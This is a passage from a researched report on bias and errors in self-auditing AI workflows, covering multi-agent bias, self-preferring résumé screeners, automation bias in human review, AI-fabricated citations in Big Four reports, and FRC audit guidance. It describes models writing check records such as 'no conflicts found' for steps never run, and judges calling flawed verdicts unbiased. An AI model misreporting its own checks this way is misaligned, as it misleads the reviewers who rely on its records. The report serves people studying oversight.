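The simplest pipeline had one agent that made predictions. Another first had a separate agent explain patterns in the data. The fullest version added a conventional statistical model, trained on other students' results, and a judge. If the language model's and the statistical model's predictions matched on pass or fail, the pipeline used the statistical model's figure. Otherwise, the judge decided.

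This cross-check worked well when only one agent was biased. On the mathematics course, when only the prediction agent had the hidden instruction to favour female students, average FBS fell by 74%, from 0.205 in the two-agent pipeline to 0.054 in the full one. When all the language-model agents had the instruction, it fell by only 30%, from 0.225 to 0.157. The second case is probably closer to a workflow that uses one model for every role, since any bias from its training would be present at every step.

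Wu and colleagues say that biased agents together produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. Their own figures for the full pipeline support this for only some of the models:

| Model | FBS with one biased agent, added up over the three agents | FBS with all three biased at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.194 | 0.143 |
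| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.128 | 0.083 |

The joint effect clearly exceeded the sum for Gemini 3. For GPT-5.4 the difference was within the margin of error, and for the other three models the joint effect was smaller than the sum. With the instruction to favour female students, adding an unbiased explanation agent at the start of the pipeline lowered the prediction agent's FBS for three models and raised it for two.

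A multi-step workflow can either amplify or suppress bias, depending on the models and on whether one step is independent of the others. The statistical model was independent because nobody had given it the hidden instruction. But in practice, such a model would reproduce any unfairness in the past results it learned from.

Testing each agent separately may not be enough to find bias in the whole system. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), from a research lab at Visa, simulated teams of agents on financial tasks such as credit scoring and income estimation. It reports patterns of bias that could not be traced to any individual agent, and it recommends evaluating the system as a whole.

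### Screeners that favour AI-written résumés

Self-preference bias becomes a question of fairness when people's prospects depend on who or what wrote their documents. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were common. Each model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, then chose the stronger of two unlabelled summaries of the same candidate, its own and the human-written one.

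The bias measure is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the other. With statistical controls for writing quality, the measure ranged from 67% to 82% among the larger models. At 82%, GPT-4o would choose its own summary in about 91 of 100 pairs of equal quality. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B also tended to choose their own summaries when human raters preferred the original, although the raters judged only a small sample.

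The results were mixed when both summaries came from models. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over GPT-4o's by 12% and over Llama 3.3 70B's by 15.5%. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama showed little preference. None of these biases was statistically significant when quality was measured by human ratings. These results suggest that the screeners partly favour AI-written prose in general, which fits the familiarity explanation. Applicants who write without AI are at a disadvantage whether a screener favours its own text or AI-written text in general.

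To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with a summary written by a person and once with one written by the screening model, and the ten résumés competed for four places. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest differences in business fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants don't compete against copies of themselves, and their qualifications vary much more, so the effect in actual hiring could be smaller.

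Whether this bias harms a particular group depends on who uses which tools. If poorer applicants have less access to them, the bias would add to existing disadvantages. But people who write in a second language might gain the most from an AI-written summary. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

Xu, Li and Jiang tried two ways to reduce the bias. First, they told the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. This cut the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. Second, they took a majority vote among the screener and two much smaller models, which reduced the bias to between 23% and 30%.

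The panel's lower bias figure doesn't show that it is better at recognising good candidates, because adding random votes would also lower the figure. If the two extra judges flipped coins, they would outvote the screener a quarter of the time, which would cut any bias in half. That would have brought GPT-4o's 82% down to 41%, compared with the 30% that the panel achieved.

Studies of race and gender bias in AI hiring differ on which groups are treated worse. According to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), some studies found a preference for White female names, others found less favourable treatment of women and minorities, and others found a bias against men. A firm therefore can't assume it knows in advance which group its tool will treat worse.

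### Can a model remove its own bias?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that asking a model to check its answer for bias and revise it can do more harm than good when the request is vague, and that detailed instructions work better, at least on tests.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, asked four small models to correct their own answers on six tests of bias and two of general reasoning. The models' average scores fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points. Qwen3-8B's score on a test involving credit decisions fell from 52.2 to 33.2. Some individual scores rose. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 33.5 to 57.8 on one of the bias tests, although its average fell by 9.5 points.

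Feng and colleagues also started the models' reasoning with a biased sentence, for example that a chief executive needs to be dominant. In 12% to 33% of cases the models produced a word such as "Wait" or "However", but they typically then justified the biased premise. This limits what firms can expect from prompting a model to pause, although such prompts help with planted errors in arithmetic.

Detailed instructions gave a much better result in Raj, Mansouri and colleagues' *Debias It Yourself* (2026). The method borrows from psychological techniques for reducing prejudice. In one version, the model answers a question, identifies any stereotype in its answer, considers why the stereotype may be wrong, and replaces it with a conclusion based on evidence. Revision of this kind, with or without additional training, took the top two average ranks against 11 earlier methods across five bias tests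 and three models. It also avoided the large losses in reasoning accuracy that some of the other methods caused.

Both papers tested Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model alone can't explain the difference. The more specific procedure is a likely reason, but the papers also scored bias differently. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to produce answers that suit the tests. Most of those tests used short sentences or multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a loan file or a performance review.

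Anti-bias prompts that work in simple tests can fail under more realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple prompts that appeared to eliminate bias in controlled hiring tests. They then added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, and according to *Before a Human Reads the Name*, the differences favoured Black and female candidates. Editing the model's internal activations to neutralise information about race and gender reduced the bias in all the scenarios tested. Most firms can't do this with a commercial model, because they have no access to its activations.

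Sivakumar and colleagues compared several debiasing prompts and found none that worked consistently across models, tasks and groups. A prompt that helps one group of clients may therefore do nothing for another, and a firm that changes its model has to test the prompt again.

Warning an AI judge about bias before its first verdict can work better than having it critique the verdict afterwards. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, studied judges that favour answers for superficial reasons such as length or confident wording, a different problem from bias between groups of people. Having a judge critique and reconsider its verdict improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of model and bias. But when wrong answers came with invented academic citations, the critique fixed only 28 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 errors, while a warning before the first verdict fixed 62. In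 the critique, the model often identified the citation as fake but still rated its verdict as unbiased. The warning is easy to add to the checker's first prompt and may also help with group bias, though this experiment didn't test that.

The other option is to train the model to correct biased reasoning. Feng and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, which raised its average score from 77.5 to 81.7. Asking the trained model to review its answers then added only 0.4 points, so nearly all the benefit came from better first answers.

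### How approved outputs influence later work

Bias can also grow over months if a firm reuses what its workflow has approved. The tool may retrieve an approved memo as a precedent for the next case, or the firm may base a template on it. The firm may also use approved outputs to train the next version of the tool.

In the example at the start, the workflow released 12 wrong files from group B and 8 from group A. Suppose the firm adds all 1,000 files to its library, and for each new file the producer retrieves five earlier ones from the same group. If the producer picks these files at random, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 27% for a client in group B and 5% for a client in group A. The checker has already missed these errors, so a similar checker may well miss them again when the producer repeats them.

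Reuse can weaken the check. A gate like the one described earlier, which accepts a document's category only if similar past documents share it, would treat an old mistake as support for a new one. If the firm measures accuracy by comparing new outputs with approved ones, the 12 wrong files count as correct.

There is little direct evidence on how strong this loop is. Xu, Li and Jiang suggest that the style favoured by screening models could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring, but they didn't simulate this. In the closest test, Feng and colleagues trained their model for two rounds on its own revisions. When they kept only revisions whose conclusions had stopped changing, the average score rose slightly in each round. Without this filter, performance got worse from round to round. However, a model that repeats the same biased conclusion every time would pass the filter.

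Sivakumar and colleagues' results suggest that changing the precedents may not be enough to remove a bias. They varied the number of examples in the prompt, how stereotypical the examples were and which occupations they covered. Some choices reduced the bias, but each model's pattern of bias across occupations stayed almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.90 with the original. A balanced library is still worth having, but it won't correct a bias already in the model. The finding also gives some reason to doubt that a few bad precedents would create an entirely new pattern.

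A firm can weaken the loop by recording how it approved each output and reusing only those that an external check or a careful human review has confirmed. The human review has to be independent, since people may simply follow a biased recommendation. The firm should also confirm a larger share of the smaller group's files. If it confirmed 5% of each group's files, the library would contain 40 precedents for group A but only 10 for group B.

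## How human review weakens when a machine has already checked the work

A firm can keep a human reviewer at the end of a self-auditing workflow and still lose most of what that person used to add. The reviewer still signs every file, but the workflow may produce more than anyone has time to read, and a pass from the automated checker makes careful reading seem unnecessary. Errors are harder to spot in polished text, the reviewer may not see the steps that produced it, and the system may write the record of its own checks. Over the years, reviewers may also become worse at finding errors because they get less practice.

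Most controlled experiments on this problem come from medicine and hiring. Experiments with auditors or lawyers are scarce, so it is unclear how well the results apply to reviewing ledgers or contracts.

### How much scrutiny a firm can afford to lose

In the contract example, the gate released 951 payment terms that nobody read, and 20 of them were wrong. Suppose the firm now has a person read those terms as well, and that without any AI check this reviewer would have caught 70% of the original 50 errors, missing the other 15.

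The checker catches 60% of the 50 errors, which leaves 20 for the reviewer. If the reviewer still catches 70%, six errors remain. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 25%, 15 remain, the same number as with no AI check. If the reviewer catches less than 25%, more errors remain than before the firm bought the tool.

Let d be the checker's detection rate, h the share of errors the reviewer would catch alone, and h′ the share the reviewer catches among those the checker missed. If someone correctly fixes everything that either of them finds, the combination beats the reviewer alone when

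(1 − d)(1 − h′) < 1 − h, or h′ > (h − d) / (1 − d)

If the checker catches 60% of errors, a reviewer who would catch 90% alone must still catch 75% of what the checker missed for the two together to do as well. A firm with good reviewers therefore has the most to lose. If the checker catches more errors than the reviewer would alone, the combination beats the reviewer alone, however little the reviewer adds. The errors that remain are probably also harder to spot, so the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them even when trying just as hard.

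Reviewers also have a sensible reason to relax, because errors are rarer after the machine's check. One contract in 20 was wrong before the check, but only one in 48 was wrong among those that passed. Even a perfect reviewer would have about a 42% chance of finding no errors in the first 40 contracts, and most people read faster after 40 clean ones.

### More work than anyone can read

If reading a contract carefully takes 15 minutes, reading 1,000 takes 250 hours. A firm that allows one 40-hour week gives the reviewer 2.4 minutes per contract. The reviewer can still open and sign every file, so the firm's records would show complete human review.

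People often review work quickly even without AI. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study of software hiring in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of research in aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially prone to skip checking automated advice when they are already under a heavy mental load.

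*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and their answers were classified as above or below a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI support, they abandoned a correct initial judgement for wrong AI advice 38 times (about 7%). They corrected an initial mistake after good advice 29 times.

Time pressure did not change the 7% figure, but it appeared to push the mistaken estimates further from the truth. The researchers had to filter their data and could not test this pattern statistically. Still, it suggests that a firm could underestimate the harm from rushed review if it counts the errors that get through but ignores their size.

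### How a machine's verdict changes what people see

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed it to how people divide their limited attention, giving less to tasks that a machine seems to be handling.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest measured effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

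| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The opening run of correct suggestions resembles a firm's successful pilot project. But these figures compare results with good advice to results with bad advice, so they include the benefit of good advice and overstate how much bad advice hurts compared with working alone. The tool was also wrong 30% of the time, an error rate no firm would knowingly accept.

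*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a smaller effect in a trial with a real language model. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

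Doctors given flawed AI recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it averaged about 28 points in those cases. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

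The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether a flawed tool is worse than no tool. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a separate experiment with 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

A randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology offers more reassuring evidence. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that pathologists went from right to wrong after seeing the AI's prediction in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). In 12 of those, they had adopted an erroneous prediction. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so they did this in about 10% of the cases where the AI was wrong. A firm measuring how well its reviewers catch the AI's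 errors should divide by the number of those errors, not by the number of files.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in ordinary clinical work by comparing the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's assessments with those of colleagues who didn't. Copying the assessments should have made the notes differ, but a classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans showed no significant differences. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, though it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors would have noticed.

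These experiments gave people a machine's recommendation. In a self-auditing workflow, the reviewer sees a finished output and a machine's verdict that it is correct. The added verdict probably lowers scrutiny further, but none of these experiments compared how people review the same work with and without such a verdict.

### When the machine's advice favours one group

A human reviewer is often a firm's main safeguard against algorithmic bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct for this bias. They recruited 575 people in the US through an online platform to screen résumés for 16 occupations, and analysed usable data from 528 of them. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Four candidates were qualified, with work histories that earlier raters had judged to be of similar quality. Two of these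 four were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified.

The AI recommendations were simulated, which let the researchers control how biased they were. The moderate levels came from the preferences of three real language models. Because each participant had to choose three people, one side always got more places than the other. For the high-status occupations, the results were:

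| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants' probability of favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favoured White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured the others | 26% | 25% |
| Always favoured the others | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the AI's hiring recommendations almost exactly and resisted extreme bias only slightly. Scepticism offered limited protection, since people who rated the recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates when the AI always favoured non-White candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, although that analysis was exploratory.

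The participants were not professional recruiters, and the design made them easy to sway, because following the advice doesn't lower the quality of the hire when candidates are equally good. However, choosing between equally good candidates is also the situation described earlier, in which each choice is defensible and only the pattern is unfair. Inattention doesn't fully explain the result, since Wilson and colleagues discarded the 15% of rounds in which someone picked the unqualified candidate.

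The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test on 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed in an earlier task. One group decided without AI. A second saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat.

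Professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, even though the researchers had warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those with the fair model did not, and those with the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair model didn't remove the bias over nationality.

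Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants' behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. The researchers also found that people's own preferences influenced their choices just as much with AI as without it.

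The professionals followed the machine less than participants in the other experiment did, perhaps because they had money at stake and their own preferences among applicants who visibly differed. A firm that relies on human review to prevent discrimination needs reviewers to filter out biased advice and keep the rest, but participants in neither experiment did this.

Human judgement can still make outcomes fairer. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared recruiters searching for candidates by hand, automatic matching, and a combination of the two on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters produced lists fairer to both genders than the AI did alone, and the lists were fairer when recruiters deliberated more. Deliberating more takes time, which automation is usually meant to save.

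### What polished text hides

A junior colleague's draft often shows its weak spots, because the writing gets vague where the writer was unsure or a number appears without a source. A language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong, and revision can remove the few signs of error there were. In the translation experiment described earlier, GPT-4's revisions made a sentence read better but left both of its factual errors in place.

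*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* argues that fluent explanations make a model's output more credible. This is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it identified had tested the effect of fluency directly. A direct test would have to give reviewers the same errors in polished and in rough text.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and images explaining the AI's reasoning did not solve the problem. In another study it cites, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. An AI checker that explains its verdicts may therefore lead reviewers to agree with it more often without being more accurate.

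Expert reviewers can miss errors in text that looks normal. Fortune (2026) reported in January that AI had invented or garbled hundreds of citations in at least 53 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each paper had three or more reviewers. Some of the citations combined elements of several real papers under a believable title. The reviewers probably never looked the references up, so the case is better evidence of what reviewers leave unchecked than of how persuasive good prose is. It also shows that extra reviewers help little when they all skip the same check.

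### Missing steps and self-written records

When people do the work, a reviewer can usually see how it developed from queries in the margin, crossed-out figures and notes of disagreement. An AI workflow may deliver only the final version. Suppose the producer reads a payment term as 45 days, the checker objects, and the reviser changes it to 30. A reviewer who sees only "30 days, verified" misses the most useful warning, which is that the producer and checker disagreed. Disagreement was also a useful sign of error in the panel of nine AI judges described earlier. A firm can preserve this evidence by showing the reviewer which items changed and their previous wording.

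Hidden steps also make an output harder to verify, because the reviewer has to reconstruct them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to check independently. A link to the exact clause should therefore help the reviewer more than a longer explanation.

The record of the check is also a problem if a model writes it. A model can write "compared with all amendments, no conflicts found" even if no step in the workflow opened the amendments. A reviewer who relies on that sentence is using one output of the system to confirm another. The lawyer in the State Farm case wrongly believed that her tool had checked its citations, and an unqualified statement in a log could lead a more careful person to the same belief.

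Ordinary software can keep a better record by logging which files the system opened, which searches it ran, what they returned and how the output changed, without relying on a model to describe the events. From this log, a reviewer can see that the system never opened the amendment. There is little experimental evidence on how reviewers treat either kind of record, so the risk described here is inferred from how these systems work.

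### Losing practice

Junior auditors and lawyers have traditionally learned by doing the routine checks that these workflows now take over. An auditor learns to spot an odd invoice by tracing a few thousand of them, so someone who has only approved a machine's findings may not recognize one, and will have trouble stepping in when the machine fails.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in the 1980s. Automation takes away the everyday practice people need but leaves them responsible for the unusual cases, which are the hardest. The public policy scholar Ben Green applies her argument to government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

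The mammogram study gives some indirect support. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were still right about 46% of the time, compared with 20% for inexperienced ones. If that difference comes from years of unaided practice, a firm that stops providing such practice will eventually have fewer people who can overrule the machine. But the study compared different people at one point in time and didn't track whether anyone's skills declined.

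Direct evidence about language models is weak. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* notes that warnings about trainees' reasoning come from opinion pieces and surveys, and that structured use of a model can improve performance in the short term. A trainee could also learn faster with a tool that points out mistakes. A firm could find out whether the tool does more to weaken or improve its reviewers' skills by having them review a few files without it each year and comparing their results over time.

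### Green's objection to human oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they share two flaws. The first is that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong and correcting for its biases.

If human oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives a false sense of security and makes it easier to adopt a tool that shouldn't be used. It also lets the agency and the vendor blame the official who approved the decision, even though that official had no realistic chance of catching the error. Green added, in comments to the Financial Times summarised by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025), that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

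Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve that justification.

People can oversee algorithms effectively in some settings. The recruiters on the hiring platform made outcomes fairer, and the lung pathologists resisted most of the AI's errors. But these results came from measuring the people and the tool together, which supports Green's demand for evidence. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues shows why a firm shouldn't skip this measurement, since every discriminatory choice in it would have satisfied a rule requiring human approval.

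Green studied policies for public agencies, but professional firms have similar incentives. A partner's signature reassures clients and identifies someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't show that anyone had the time or information to find an error. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) also questions the assumption, in newer US policy, that accountability stays intact as long as a person reviews the output.

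### What improves review, and what it costs

The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's output. Reviewers who see the tool's answer first may read a contract clause with that answer in mind. If the tool gives the payment term as "30 days from invoice", a reviewer who has already read the clause as "30 days from the end of the month" is likely to notice the difference.

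There is limited evidence that reviewers do better when they form their own view before seeing the AI's. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically beat the AI alone. Reviewers who form a view first can also still be swayed by the AI, as the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* were when they overturned some of their own correct estimates.

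Forming an independent view of all 1,000 contracts means doing the work again, which removes most of the saving from using AI. Even ordinary use of AI can take longer. In an earlier trial that *AI Consilium* cites, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. An independent first reading therefore makes most sense for a sample of files and for the few judgements that matter most.

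Another approach is to tell reviewers where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and six cases, three of them with deliberate errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Each rating averaged the judgements of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

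This is encouraging for self-auditing workflows, because the traffic light is itself an AI check. It suggests that a checker's verdict can improve human review when it varies with the quality of the work, unlike a tick that appears on nearly every file. But the researchers planted the errors, and other models may spot planted errors more easily than the ones they tend to make themselves. If all three models share a misreading, the light will be green and the doctor may be less careful than without it. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it's unclear which one helped.

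The evidence on training is mixed. Twenty hours of it did not protect the doctors in Pakistan, but the trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without it. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between, for example, race and status. They were then up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype. The test takes only about five minutes, but the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure were not statistically significant. The participants also knew they were in a study, and the effect may fade in daily work.

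The professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well. Feedback seems especially valuable, because a reviewer who never hears about missed errors has no reason to slow down, but it requires someone to establish the right answer later. Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest monitoring overrides, since some of their participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences.

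### Published failures at Deloitte, KPMG and PwC

In 2025 and 2026, errors that look like AI fabrications turned up in published reports from all of the Big Four, the largest accounting and consulting networks. The cases at Deloitte, KPMG and PwC show that such errors can get past a firm's approval process.

Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a 237-page report for the government, published in July 2025, on a system for enforcing welfare rules. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), a researcher noticed references to nonexistent academic papers and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of Azure OpenAI, a commercial language model service, and said the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations. Deloitte had to refund part of the $290,000 fee.

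The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly $1.6 million for a 526-page plan to deal with shortages of health workers, and published it in May 2025. In November a local news outlet, the Independent, found that the plan cited made-up papers to support cost-effectiveness analyses. Some of these papers were credited to real researchers who had never worked together. Deloitte Canada told Paoli it stood by its recommendations and would correct a small number of citations. It said AI had not written the report and had only supported some of the research citations.

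Both firms said their conclusions were unaffected. That may be true, but it is hard to accept without further evidence when a cost estimate cites an invented paper. If the conclusion doesn't depend on that paper, readers may also wonder what it is based on.

KPMG's *Total Experience*, a marketing report on customer service, came out in October 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, examined the report's references in June 2026. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of the 45 citations were accurate. According to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026), 28 of the others altered the details of a real source, and 12 were too vague for anyone to establish whether a source existed. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* describes all 40 titles as fake, which slightly overstates the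 problem because 28 of them referred to real sources.

The report's errors went beyond its footnotes. Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the bank UBS and the UK's National Health Service disputed its account of how they use AI in comments to the Financial Times (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). The report also described an Emirates chatbot as changing customers' bookings by itself, which InternetUA says the chatbot could not do. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. By then, according to InternetUA, some of the false claims had appeared in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, so another firm's research tool could repeat them.

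PwC followed in July 2026 with four reports on AI and electric vehicles in the Middle East. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes them as designed to bring in consulting work. According to Constantin's *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (2026), GPTZero found errors in the reports and the Financial Times confirmed them. The errors included fake footnotes, misattributed claims and invented sources. One footnote, for a PwC survey of chief executives, linked to a news article that never mentioned the survey. Another link contained a tag showing it had come from ChatGPT.

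GPTZero profits from publicity about such errors, but its findings in the KPMG and PwC cases don't rest on its software alone. The newspaper verified them, and the organisations KPMG had named disputed KPMG's claims.

None of these accounts describes a self-checking tool. Deloitte Australia disclosed using a language model but no automated check of its output, and Deloitte Canada described only limited help with citations. For KPMG, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) states that the system and the extent of AI involvement remain unconfirmed. The tag in PwC's link shows that someone used ChatGPT to find a page, but not who or what wrote the surrounding text. The cases therefore show people with the authority to publish approving work whose sources nobody had properly checked, but they are not evidence about self-auditing.

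These cases also can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many reports the firms produced with AI and checked well. Outsiders found the errors because the reports were public and anyone could look up the references, which the firms could have done before publication. Most audit files, contract reviews and client memos are confidential, so a similar error there might go unnoticed until a client acts on it.

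## What professional and legal rules require of the people responsible

Accountants, lawyers and surveyors stay responsible for work they delegate to AI, even if the AI has checked it. The rules are less clear about how carefully a person must review that work. Most binding rules predate self-auditing workflows, and most newer guidance on AI is voluntary.

### The FRC's guidance for auditors

The FRC published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* on 30 March 2026. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator, and as a record of good practice rather than a response to poor audits.

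The guidance sets no minimum accuracy for a tool and no minimum amount of human review, leaving both to professional judgement. The binding duties come from existing standards. *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, points to ISQM (UK) 1, which covers a firm's system of quality management, and ISA (UK) 220, which covers quality on a single audit. Under these standards, the firm and the partner in charge are fully responsible for the audit, however autonomous the tool is.

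The FRC sorts the risks to audit quality into three categories:

- **Deficient output.** The tool produces something wrong or incomplete, such as a wrong payment term.
- **Misuse of output.** The output is sound, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, an auditor might mistake a tool's summary of the leases in a set of contracts for a summary of everything in them, and so miss other obligations.
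- **Non-compliant methodology.** The tool and the staff both do what the firm intended, but the firm's audit method falls short of auditing standards.

The third category may matter most for a self-auditing workflow, because if a firm's method gives too much weight to the checker's pass as evidence, every audit team that follows the method will make the same mistake.

Outputs can also be deficient because of how the parts of a system combine. Amplification risk arises when later steps can magnify a small error or bias from an earlier one. The FRC distinguishes this from information distortion, where meaning gets lost over several steps even though each step works properly, and from interface risk, where components fail to pass on data or interpret it differently.

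The guidance recommends placing reviews at the right points and removing unnecessary steps, since each step, including an AI checker, can magnify or distort what it receives. The experiments on chains of agents support the idea that steps can amplify bias, although some pipelines reduced it instead. The FRC notes that when a component is meant to catch these problems, the risk can be treated as a risk that this component performs badly, so the firm has to test the checker as well as the system that produces the output.

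### Four kinds of mitigation

A firm can reduce the risk of deficient output through system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. System design includes splitting work into smaller tasks and using software for calculations.

The four can partly replace one another. DataSnipper's *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, a software vendor's account of a talk by Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology, quotes him as saying that a firm planning very thorough review can probably tolerate more errors when it tests a tool, "and vice versa". This is reasonable if the review is as thorough as planned. But people tend to check work less carefully when a machine has already checked it, so a firm that accepts a less accurate tool on this basis needs evidence that its reviewers catch the extra errors.

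Certification is a firm's process for confirming that a tool works as intended. The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use case, so approval for extracting payment terms would not cover finding leases. Tests may cover a diverse range of ordinary and unusual cases, as well as known weaknesses such as overconfidence. Firms may recertify a tool because an update has changed its performance, its use has changed, there are signs of a problem or time has passed. This approach fits the evidence that correction and corruption rates vary with the prompt and the mix of work.

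The guidance also describes limited releases, in which a few teams try a tool before full certification. These teams often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside the tool. This takes more work at first, but it gives the firm human answers to compare with the tool's.

The guidance is about audit quality, so it gives less attention to fairness. It includes a suggestion that firms test for known biases, but none that they compare error rates between groups of people. A tool could therefore pass certification even if most of its errors were in one group's files.

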